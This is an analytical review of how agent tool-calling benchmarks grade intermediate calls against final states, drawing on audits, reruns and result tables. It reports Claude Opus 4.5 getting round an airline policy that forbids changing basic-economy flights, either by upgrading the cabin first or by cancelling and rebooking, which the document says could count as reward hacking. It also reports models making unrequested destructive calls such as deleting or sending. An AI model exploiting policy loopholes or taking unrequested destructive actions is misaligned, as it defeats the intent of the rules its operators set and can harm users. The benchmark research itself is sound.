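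For BFCL, Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 multi-turn runs, 25 that the grader passed and 25 that it failed. Five of the failures were empty responses, and in the other 20, the final state didn't match the expected one. Some of these mismatches were real failures, in which the agent had left out a required action. Others came from differences in punctuation, details that didn't matter to the task, or runs that ended before the agent could make a correction. Only the last of these causes concerns the steps of a run, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 20 mismatches fall into each group.

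Their list of faults does include "trajectory lock-in", which sounds like the penalising of valid routes. They name it in the summary and the conclusion but give no count or example. The audit therefore shows that graders and experts often disagree, but not how often intermediate calls are the reason.

There are other reasons to treat the percentages with care. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested only one model on each benchmark, and the error rate depends on the model as well as the grader. An agent that explores more before acting will run into strict checks more often than one that takes the shortest route. With one model, the audit can't show whether correcting the errors would change any rankings. The paper also introduces their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they had an interest in finding faults in the existing ones. They say their τ²-Bench runs come from its retail tasks, but the \$708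 example is about flights, which belong to its airline tasks. The 112 runs may include both, or the example may come from somewhere else.

### The same benchmark, run 23 times

LiveMCPBench had the highest rate of disagreement, and its scores were also unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup on its 95 tasks 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is close to the standard deviation of about 4.7 points we would expect if every task had a 69.4% chance of passing on each run, independently of the others.

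Part of the instability comes from the way the benchmark builds its criteria. For each task, a language model lists the key points a good run should cover, and then a language model judges the run against that list. Both the list and the judgement can change when the grading is repeated. A new list could omit an intermediate step that the previous one required, so the same behaviour might fail under one list and pass under the other. The benchmark includes steps written by human annotators, but uses them only if the model fails to produce a list.

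The agent also behaved differently in each run, and the experiment doesn't separate the two sources of variation. Separating them would require judging the same 95 recorded runs repeatedly. The reruns do show that a correction worth 5 points would be hard to detect on this benchmark by comparing one run before the change with one after. They don't show whether the scores are too low on average.

### A rise from 42% to 95%

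Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. A researcher at the company then found that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991..., that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the company fixed the bugs and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, the score was 95%.

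The 53-point gain can't be attributed to corrected grading alone, because the scaffold also became less restrictive. Fixing the grader changes the scores for work the model has already done, while a freer scaffold lets the model do better work. Anthropic doesn't say how many points came from each change. Regrading the original runs with the repaired grader would have taken little effort and separated the two effects, at least for the tasks whose descriptions stayed the same.

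None of the grading faults Anthropic names involves intermediate calls. The rejected number was a final answer, and an agent will fail a task that nobody can reproduce exactly, whatever route it takes. The scaffold may well have restricted the steps the model could take, but that would have affected what the model did rather than how the grader marked it. Anthropic gives a similar example from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions got worse marks than models that ignored them.

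### How much of this comes from intermediate calls?

Nobody has isolated the effect of corrected grading on scores, so any figure for it is a bound or a guess. Anthropic says that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. This observation is useful because it comes from people who read many runs, but Anthropic gives no count of such cases.

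Among benchmarks that mainly check the final state, only τ²-Bench gives an upper limit on how many points penalised steps could account for. The limit is 6.3 points for one model, and the true figure is probably far lower. BFCL's multi-turn tasks give no useful limit, because 20 of the 50 runs that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined failed on a state mismatch of unknown cause.

The effect could be much larger when a grader compares a single response with all the calls a turn needs. If a share $d$ of the tasks need a call that depends on an earlier result, a model that never guesses can score at most $1 - d$. In CONFETTI, 93 of the 313 user turns need several calls. If all 93 had such a dependency, and the benchmark graded whole turns from a single response, a model that never guesses could score at most about 70%. But CONFETTI asks for one call at a time, which avoids the problem, so this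 30-point loss is hypothetical.

Measuring the effect properly would not be difficult. Agarwal and colleagues have already shown how to do it for arguments, by holding the model's outputs fixed and changing only the checker. For intermediate calls, researchers could grade complete recorded runs twice, once with strict matching of calls and once with a rule that ignores harmless extra calls and accepts any workable order, while comparing arguments the same way both times. Experts would then need to read the runs that changed from fail to pass, because some of the extra calls will turn out to have been harmful.

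## Does checking only the final state solve the problem?

Checking only the final state removes most of the errors described so far, because a grader that ignores the calls can't penalise a sensible extra lookup or an unusual order. But a state check can pass a run with harmful calls whose effects don't show in the final state. It can also fail a good run if the expected state is wrong, or if more than one end state would be acceptable.

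### Grading the result instead of the route

Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced instead of checking for fixed sequences of tool calls. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), Google engineers who work on coding agents, give similar advice in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, warning that on complex tasks a model may take an unexpected but correct path. For simple tasks with one best solution, however, they recommend a strict check that the agent made a particular call. In their example, a developer asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the test fails unless the agent searches the web. A check on the answer alone would pass an agent that answered from memory and happened to be right.

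Mullen and Gunderman also want to know why a score changed after a developer edited the agent's prompt, which an overall pass rate doesn't explain. They therefore recommend running small tests of specific behaviour alongside large benchmarks. These tests matter less for a leaderboard that only compares how many tasks agents complete.

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuel tank example to show that grading by matching calls can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. The reference solution makes one call, `fillTank(amount=20)`.

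| Amounts the agent adds | Total | Does the reference call appear? | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | yes | correct |
| 10, then 10 | 20 | no | correct |
| 20, then 10 | 30 | yes | wrong |

A grader that checks for the reference call fails the agent that adds 10 twice and passes the one that overfills the tank. Checking the final state grades all three runs correctly.

Kim and colleagues' own benchmark has 145 tasks that use live Korean public services, such as company disclosures and traffic data, and need five calls on average. If a task changes something, the grader computes a short code from the final state and compares it with the code for the expected state. If a task asks for a fact, the grader checks the answer. The benchmark also scores the calls, but only averages that score over tasks the model solved:

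$$\text{Action} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{Corr} + \text{Eff}\right), \qquad \text{Eff} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{dup}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + \frac{N_{\text{opt}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Corr is the share of reference calls that appear in the run. $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of calls the agent made, $N_{\text{dup}}$ the number of redundant duplicates, and $N_{\text{opt}}$ the number that the best solution needs. Eff drops to zero if the agent exceeds the task's limit on calls.

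The fuel tank example shows why the grader has to check the outcome first. If the limit allows two calls, the agent that overfills the tank has a Corr of 1 and an Eff of 0.75, for an Action score of 0.875. The agent that adds 10 twice has a Corr of 0 and an Eff of 0.5, for a score of 0.25, assuming the grader counts its second call as a duplicate. Ranking runs by this score alone would put the run that overfills the tank well ahead of the correct one.

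GPT-5.1 had the highest Action score in their tests, at 0.588, and solved 37.1% of tasks on a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.427 but solved 46.6%. The comparison is rough because each model's Action score is averaged over a different set of solved tasks. Kim and colleagues had the same problem when they trained their own small model. More training data raised the share of tasks it could solve in four attempts from 40.0% to 46.9%, but lowered its Action score. They explain that the score fell because the newly solved tasks were longer, and even correct runs on long tasks tend to be less efficient.

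### What BFCL's multi-turn checker compares

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, read the code of BFCL's multi-turn checker in version 2026.3.23 of its software. After each user turn, the checker runs the model's calls in order on a set of simulated services, and runs the reference calls on an identical set. The turn passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Every service has the same public attributes as its counterpart. The checker skips private attributes, whose names begin with an underscore.
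2. Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn appears among the model's results so far, in any order. If the reference calls returned the same result twice, the model needs it twice too.

A turn also fails if the reference solution includes a call and the model makes none that the software can read. The whole conversation fails if it exceeds the step limit. BFCL's code contains a check on the order of calls, but it is disabled.

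Extra calls are therefore not penalized, provided the public state still matches the reference's. An agent could check the account balance five times before buying shares and still pass. The earlier run that placed the right order without looking up the price fails the second condition.

Kovalenko and Redchych summarise BFCL as checking only the final state, which leaves out this second condition. A state check alone would test very little in many of BFCL's tasks. In the base category, which has no deliberately missing tools or information, 532 of the 1,142 reference calls only read data, and at least 299 of the 734 turns consist entirely of such calls. A model could pass those turns by making any call that changed nothing, such as asking for the wrong company's share price.

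But requiring the reference results means a model must make every reference lookup, even when it could find the same information another way. Suppose the reference lists the contents of a folder and a model searches for the file by name. Both find the file, but the tools return different results, so the model fails. The same can happen with the fuel tank if a model adds 10 twice instead of 20 once. If the function returns the new fuel level, the second call's result matches the reference. If it returns the amount added, neither call returns 20, so the model fails even though the tank holds the right amount.

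Counting all the results so far makes the rule a little more lenient, because a model doesn't have to repeat a lookup it made in an earlier turn.

The checker can also miss a mistake because the affected state, such as the file system's current folder, is private. A model that moves to the wrong folder can pass the turn, and the mistake shows up only if a later call depends on being in the right folder.

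### Comparing databases and testing conditions

τ-bench's comparison of final databases, unlike BFCL's checker, doesn't require the results of lookups, so an agent can find a customer's booking in whatever way it likes. *A Matter of TASTE* notes that τ-bench also supports checks on the agent's actions and on what it tells the user, but that most tasks leave them out of the main score. The paper uses the final state alone, and accepts that doing so overlooks efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

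Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five kinds of check, and each task can use any combination:

- comparing the database with the expected one
- testing whether specific conditions hold in the final state
- judging the conversation against a written statement, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"
- checking that the agent told the user certain information
- checking that every reference call appears in the run

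In the telecom tasks, an agent helps a customer fix a phone, and the grader checks only specific conditions. If the customer has no signal, for example, it might check whether the phone's service is connected at the end.

A full comparison fails a run over any lasting difference, even a harmless one, while a list of conditions misses any change its designers didn't think to test for. If the only condition for the share order were that a buy order for 150 OMEG shares exists at 457.23, an agent that also sold the customer's other shares would pass.

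Conditions can at least stop an agent from passing by doing nothing. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, an agent passed that way after transferring the user to a human. Barres and colleagues start each telecom task by creating one or more faults, such as switching on airplane mode. They then verify that the conditions don't all hold until every reference fix is in place.

### Harmful calls that leave no trace

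An agent that deletes a file and recreates it with the same contents can leave the same state as one that never touched it. Kovalenko and Redchych built CAREFUL-Bench to distinguish such runs. It uses BFCL's multi-turn tasks and adds rules about the effects of calls.

Kovalenko and Redchych needed to know what each of BFCL's 128 functions does before they could write the rules. The function descriptions cover arguments and return values but contain no warning that a call deletes, sends or pays. They ran the functions in BFCL's simulators and compared the state before and after each call. They took calls from the reference solutions and from 4,388 recorded conversations with six models, and generated more to cover the rest.

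Any function that changed the state in a successful call counts as a write, and the others count as reads. This gave 49 writes and 79 reads. Repeating each write showed that, for 16 of them, a second identical call can change the state further. Deleting a file a second time has no further effect, because the call fails harmlessly.

The simulators can't be used to determine which writes are destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych define destructive calls as those that delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. They and two Claude models labelled the functions independently, and a function counted as destructive if any of the four labelled it so, which gave 24 functions. The labellers disagreed on some of these. For example, one function overwrites a file, and both models but neither human labelled it destructive.

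Kovalenko and Redchych then replayed recorded runs one call at a time. Under their rules, a conversation succeeds if it passes BFCL's checker, the model makes no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and the model doesn't repeat a successful write with the same arguments when the repeat could have a further effect. All the reference solutions pass.

They tested 11 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and two models available through an API, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A budget of \$100 ruled out larger API models. These are some of the results for the 200 conversations in the base category:

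| Model | BFCL score | Score with the added rules | Change in points | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | −14.5 | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | −4.0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | −2.5 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | −3.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | −5.5 | 30 |

The leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, loses credit for 29 conversations that BFCL's checker had passed, all because of unrequested destructive calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 trails it in all four multi-turn categories under BFCL's scoring but beats it in all four under the added rules. Sonnet's average over the categories falls from 64.9% to 59.1%, while Llama-xLAM-2-8B's falls from 70.1% to 53.6%.

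Kovalenko and Redchych say that the added rules preserve the ranking of the open models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on the base category, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, the smaller xLAM-2-3B overtakes Llama-xLAM-2-8B at the top of the base ranking. The ranking by average over all four categories doesn't change. Five of the 11 open models score below 10% on the base category, so they have few passes to lose.

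The leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, loses more points when a function the task needs is missing. In one category, BFCL withholds such a function until a later turn, so the model should wait. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls in that category and lost 22 points. Kovalenko and Redchych explain that models often substitute a destructive function for the missing one.

It is less clear how many of these calls would have hurt a user. Kovalenko and Redchych don't say how many took effect, and they state no exception to their rule for calls that return an error. An agent that tries to send a message, gets an error and then sends it successfully has made two destructive calls where the reference has one. All 29 of the leader's lost conversations passed BFCL's state check, so some of the extra calls may have failed or changed nothing. Others may have had consequences that the simulator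 doesn't model. Contacting customer support, for example, changes nothing in the simulator but would take up someone's time in real use.

The rules also bring back some of the reference matching that a state check avoids. Suppose the reference solution moves a file, but an agent copies it to the new location and deletes the original. The files end up the same, but the deletion counts as unrequested. An agent that adds 20 units of fuel in two calls of 10 would also fail, because the second call repeats a successful write and changes the state again. That rule makes sense for payments, where a repeated call is usually a mistake, but here the second call was needed.

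The disputed labels barely affect the leader's drop, which stays between 14.0 and 14.5 points whichever annotator's list of destructive functions the scorer uses. The number of unrequested calls varies much more. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the total over all four categories ranges from 70 with one author's list to 201 with the combined list.

Extra calls that do no harm still cost money. On the base category, steps containing only calls beyond the reference used about 15% of the input tokens for each of the two Claude models, and up to 28% for the open models. A developer could report that cost alongside accuracy without failing a model for a cautious lookup.

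### Asking before acting

BFCL's developers write the user's messages in advance, so the user can't answer the agent's questions. Suppose an agent looks up the OMEG price and asks the user to confirm an order for 150 shares at 457.23, or about \$68,585. No answer comes, and the turn fails because the order is missing. In the base category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive call, and none of those 322 includes a request for confirmation first. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model to confirm before destructive calls, which lowered its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by about 1.5 points.

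Failing the agent may be reasonable, since the user has already said what to buy and how much, and an agent that questioned every clear instruction would be tiresome. But without a reply, the checker can't distinguish an agent that would place the order after a "yes" from one that has given up.

Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who can reply. The user agrees if the agent proposes a destructive action that the reference takes in that turn. If the agent proposes only actions that the reference doesn't take, the user refuses and repeats the request. The user also repeats the request if the agent asks a question without proposing an action, provided the agent hasn't already made calls in that turn. The script checks only which function the agent proposes, so the user would also agree to a proposal to buy 1,500 shares.

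They ran eight models through all 800 conversations with this user and compared each with its own earlier run:

| Model | Answers given | Conversations gained | Conversations lost | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 116 | 84 | 49 | +4.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 13 | 14 | 5 | +1.1 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 3 | 11 | 4 | +0.9 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 83 | 11 | 5 | +0.7 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 1 | 15 | 9 | +0.7 |
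| Hammer2.1-7B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 122 | 71 | 74 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 427 | 11 | 14 | −0.4 |

Only Claude Haiku 5.5 improved by more than chance could explain. It passed 29 of the 101 conversations in which the user answered it at least once, compared with 11 of the same conversations before. Llama-xLAM-2-8B gained 0.9 points although the user answered it only three times, which shows how much scores vary between runs. Qwen3-8B asked many questions but often didn't act on the replies. Of the 38 times the user said yes, it made the proposed call 11 times and no call 15 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran only the base category with this user, and its 2.5-point gain there could be due to chance.

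Even Haiku's gain came mostly from clarifying questions. Of the 800 conversations, 712 need at least one destructive call, and Haiku completed only six of those with every such call confirmed. No other model completed more than one. BFCL's silent user penalises an agent that asks permission, but these models ask so rarely that the penalty hardly affects their scores. The penalty would matter more for a model trained to ask.

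Kovalenko and Redchych also tried labelling the functions as read-only or destructive in their descriptions, in case the models lacked that information. None of the eight models' behavior changed measurably. The prompt didn't tell the models to use the labels, so the experiment leaves open whether an explicit instruction would work.

### A loophole in the airline's policy

A state check accepts any route to the expected state, but the benchmark's designers still have to decide what that state is. τ²-Bench's airline policy forbids changes to flights on basic economy tickets. In one task, a distressed customer with such a ticket wants to fly two days later, and the agent is supposed to refuse.

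Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead chose to upgrade the customer's cabin first and then change the flights. It did so because the policy allowed any passenger to change cabin, and allowed passengers outside basic economy to change flights. The customer would pay more but travel on the right day. The benchmark marked the run as a failure.

Grading the intermediate calls more leniently would not have made this run pass. The upgrade was a valid step that made the next one possible, but together the two steps led to a state that the benchmark did not allow.

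Whether the benchmark was wrong depends on whose interests count. In the launch post, Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but concedes that in other contexts such a workaround could count as reward hacking, where a model games the rules in unintended ways. Anthropic is more cautious in the model's system card, a longer report on its abilities and safety, saying that the model kept to the letter of the policy while reaching an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. The model also found a second way round the rule, cancelling the booking and making a new one. Either workaround would probably please the customer but might not please the airline.

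To fix the airline tasks, their designers could either accept both end states or reword the policy so that refusing is clearly right. Anthropic tested the second option and found that the model stopped using the loopholes once the policy explicitly prohibited every route to a change.

Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed the loopholes along with other faults in the tasks and their grading:

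| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 look equally good, and Opus 4.1 is 7 points behind. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 leads by about 10 points and the other two are level. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the rise comes from the loopholes, and it had an interest in the result because it made all three models. It advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

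Other groups have found faults in the same tasks. *𝜏³-Bench*, a later version from τ-bench's creator, Sierra, includes corrections from Anthropic and an Amazon audit, but it still grades its new banking tasks by changes to a database. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the excluded tasks had the wrong passenger details in the answer key, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would fail those tasks regardless of which calls it made.

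## What does a correct outcome fail to show about the steps?

A correct outcome doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule on the way or got the right answer by luck. Estimates of the share of successful runs with such a fault range from under 1% to 83%, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a fault. The case for requiring sound steps is strongest when the procedure is part of the task, and weakest when the only fault is a failed call that changed nothing.

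### Right answers with wrong working

Researchers first argued about this in mathematics, where a model writes out its working before giving an answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared training a model with feedback on its final answers and with feedback on each step. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

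The researchers tested methods that each generated 96 solutions to a problem and chose one, by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model that scores solutions). They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. For the second measure, human annotators read the working of 200 correctly answered problems per method.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
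|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave almost the same share of wrong answers. But the model trained on final answers alone had faulty steps behind 19.8% of its right answers, compared with about 11% for the other model. These figures are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a step, and rise to 31.7% if one objection were enough.

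Some of the wrong steps were also fairly harmless. In one example, the model correctly works out that a man uses six face masks a day, writes the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day", and then multiplies by two to get the right answer of 12. The arithmetic is fine, so the mistake would matter to a teacher but not to someone who only needs to know how many masks to buy.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for feedback on steps. They used the harder MATH dataset and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels chose among many solutions to each problem, and chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for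 a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the feedback differed. Feedback on steps gave the best results at every amount of data. Whole-solution judgments from the large step-trained model came second, and final-answer checks came last. The large model could reject a right answer with bad working, which an answer check can't do, so some of the weakness of outcome feedback came from these false positives. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found little difference between step and outcome feedback because they had fewer step labels.

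Reward models trained on steps usually do poorly on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, according to a finding cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained against such a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better. Feedback on outcomes can also teach a model to check steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on outcome labels, and it agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea in a training method that rewards a model only for predicting outcomes correctly but also improves its step checking.

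Most of this evidence is about how to train models, not how to grade them. Lightman and colleagues themselves scored their reward models by final answers. The most relevant finding for grading is the share of right answers that contain a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to understate this problem, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas in other work bad behaviour can help an agent get a good score.

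### Human judgements of tool calls

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action, such as a tool call, is less clear-cut than that of a line of mathematics, so researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Even that may be impractical, since *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that researchers couldn't measure one step's effect on the outcome with a feasible number of replays.

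*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) relied on human judgement instead. This benchmark from the data company Scale AI has 485 questions that need a chain of dependent tool calls, with tools such as web search, a calculator and stock prices. A model proposed one step at a time, and an annotator marked each step as correct if it was a reasonable move towards the answer, and otherwise rewrote it before the model continued. This gave 1,731 step labels.

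Nath and colleagues then tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered the questions and also chose between each faulty step and the annotator's correction. The two scores correlated at 0.63, so one explains about 40% of the variation in the other. OpenAI's o1-preview came first on both, getting 61.8% of final answers and 80.2% of step comparisons right. Llama 3.1 70B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on step comparisons, by 70.8% to 66.5%, but scored much lower on final answers, with 35.7% to Claude's 58.0%. The researchers say that the Llama models sometimes stopped early or called tools in the wrong format, which the step comparisons wouldn't reveal.

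This correlation is weak evidence that good steps lead to good answers, because the models were judging someone else's steps. It also doesn't show how many right answers followed wrong steps.

Nath and colleagues also trained reward models to choose the best of 30 attempts by a small Llama model. The one trained on steps chose a right answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the one trained on outcomes. That looks like a win for checking steps, but the result depended heavily on how they turned the step scores into one score for the run. These are the results for a fine-tuned version of the small model:

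| Score for the whole run | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average step score | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.1% |

The product of the step scores estimates the chance that every step is right. Lightman and colleagues found that it worked best in mathematics, but here it came last. Nath and colleagues explain that a mistake lowers both the average and the lowest score even if the agent recovers, and that the product tends to be higher for short runs. Taking the highest score worked best. That score tended to come from a late step, so the method mostly ignored early mistakes and was quite close to grading the outcome. This was one experiment with a small model and labels written by GPT-4o, so the result may not hold more widely.

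*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often successful runs contain wrong steps. Two experts labelled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. A step got +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussion.

| Tasks from | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs | Average steps in a successful run |
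|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions from Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 64.6% | 2.7 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 12.4% | 62.6% | 4.0 |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 31.9% | 11.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 48.0% | 12.6 |

On τ²-Bench, this averages about one wrong step per successful run. These steps probably cluster in a minority of runs, because the experts also gave −1 to every later step that depended on a mistake, until the agent corrected it. On BFCL, fewer than one in 25 steps were wrong, so the outcome was a fairly good guide to whether the steps were correct.

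The labels are lenient toward intermediate calls in two ways. A sensible search that finds nothing gets 0, so the agent loses no points for exploring. An agent that notices its own mistake and fixes it gets +1 for the fix.

### Whether every call could run

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead of human judges, and checks only whether each call could run. A call can run if the tool is available, the arguments fit the tool's definition, the information the call relies on exists, and the environment accepts the call. A prefix, meaning the first few calls of a run, is executable if every call in it could run. The program has no reference solution, so any order or choice of tools can get full credit.

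For a run with $T$ calls, the first-error depth (FED) is the position of the first call that couldn't run. If all of them could, it is $T + 1$. Two rates follow from it:

$$\text{TER} = \Pr(\text{FED} = T + 1), \qquad \text{RR} = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{FED} \le T)$$

The trajectory executability rate (TER) is the share of runs in which every call could run. The recovery rate (RR) is the share of the remaining runs that succeeded anyway.

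Suppose that in the share order, the agent first requests the price of "Omega Industries", and the tool returns an error because it requires a ticker. The agent then looks up the ticker, gets the price and places the right order. The first-error depth is 1 out of 4 calls. The run lowers the executability rate and raises the recovery rate, and it passes a state check.

If $s$ is the success rate of fully executable runs, overall success splits into two parts:

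$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \text{TER} \cdot s + (1 - \text{TER}) \cdot \text{RR}$$

Two agents can therefore have the same success rate when one rarely makes an invalid call and the other makes many and recovers.

Rezaeian and colleagues, at Oracle, tested this on 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks, 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, which also simulates tools with a changing state, and the 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-Bench. They ran three models with four agent designs each, for 6,768 runs in total. The designs all build on ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Prompt Planning adds a plan that the agent may ignore. Plan-Conditioned ReAct gives the agent the plan as instructions. Dual-Loop does the same, but a model checks the plan for errors first. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on BFCL:

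| Agent design | Final success | Fully executable runs (TER) | Runs with an invalid call | Recovery rate (RR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.61 | 0.69 | 61 | 0.00 |
| Prompt Planning | 0.78 | 0.78 | 44 | 0.00 |
| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | 0.94 | 0.47 | 106 | 0.88 |
| Dual-Loop | 0.94 | 0.94 | 12 | 0.00 |

Plan-Conditioned ReAct succeeded on 94% of tasks, but only 47% of its runs were fully executable. About half of its successes came after an invalid call. Dual-Loop had the same success rate with almost no invalid calls, so a leaderboard of final scores would show the two as equal. With a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, the Plan-Conditioned agent succeeded in 148 of 200 runs, and 138 of those successes followed an invalid call.

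It is strange that ReAct and Prompt Planning never recovered in the combined 105 runs where they made invalid calls, while Plan-Conditioned ReAct recovered nearly nine times out of ten on the same tasks. Recovery on BFCL isn't generally that rare, since Agarwal and colleagues found correct turns with a failed call for every model they tested. The agents may have made different kinds of invalid calls. An agent following a plan written before any tool had run might start with a bad argument and fix it easily, whereas an invalid call by plain ReAct might mean it had already lost track of the task.

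Checking the plan first also didn't always help. On the τ³-Bench tasks with GPT-5.4, plain ReAct had the highest executability rate, at 0.95. In a separate test on the same benchmark, adding a plan checker didn't measurably change the rate. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans become outdated when a user keeps adding information.

### When a failed call does no harm

Rezaeian and colleagues give an example of a harmless failure. An agent has to delete a contact and passes the phone number where the tool requires the contact's stored identifier. The tool rejects the call and nothing changes. The agent then searches for the contact, gets the identifier and deletes the right entry. The user gets what they asked for after one wasted call, but the run counts as not executable from the first step.

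This run may be no worse than one with no errors. Trying something and reading the error message is often a reasonable way to learn how a tool works, and people do it all the time. A benchmark that required every call to run without error would penalise agents for learning this way and reward those that happened to know the tool already.

A more serious problem is that harmful calls usually run. An order for 1,500 shares instead of 150 is executable, and so are most of the destructive calls that Kovalenko and Redchych counted, while a rejected call has usually changed nothing. Requiring every call to be executable would therefore fail many harmless runs and pass many harmful ones.

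An invalid call is still some evidence about the agent. The agent that used a phone number as an identifier was guessing, and in another system the guess might have matched someone else's record. Knowing that half of an agent's successes involve a failed call helps a developer decide where to add checks. Rezaeian and colleagues present executability as a reliability signal to report next to final success, and say it doesn't prove that a run was correct or safe.

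### Actions that can't be undone

Fan and colleagues argue that steps matter more with tools than in mathematics, because an agent can't unsend an email the way it can cross out a wrong line of algebra. A state check detects such harm only if the simulator records it.

This is a good argument for forbidding particular actions and for requiring whatever has to come before them, such as the customer's consent. It doesn't support requiring every step in a reference solution, because some deviations, such as reading a price twice or never looking at the watchlist, have no irreversible effect. A grader based on this argument would only need to check a list of risky actions and their preconditions.

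Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, built a benchmark along these lines. Its 47 tasks come from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer would pay for a walker and ordering it. Submitting an appeal or sending medical records to the wrong party can't be undone. The agent has one tool for asking questions, which never changes anything, and another for acting. Whenever the agent acts, a program checks three things:

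- whether the agent has the permission it needs, such as the patient's consent
- whether the facts it relies on come from a source it has already confirmed
- whether the task prohibits the action

A run passes only if it also reaches every required outcome. The benchmark does not require a fixed sequence of calls, and some outcomes have several acceptable versions, so an agent can ask extra questions without losing marks, up to a limit of 150 actions. This shows that a benchmark can require correct procedure without penalising valid intermediate steps.

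### When the procedure is part of the task

In patient advocacy, getting consent is part of the job. An agent that gets a patient a walker by sharing their records without permission hasn't done what the patient asked.

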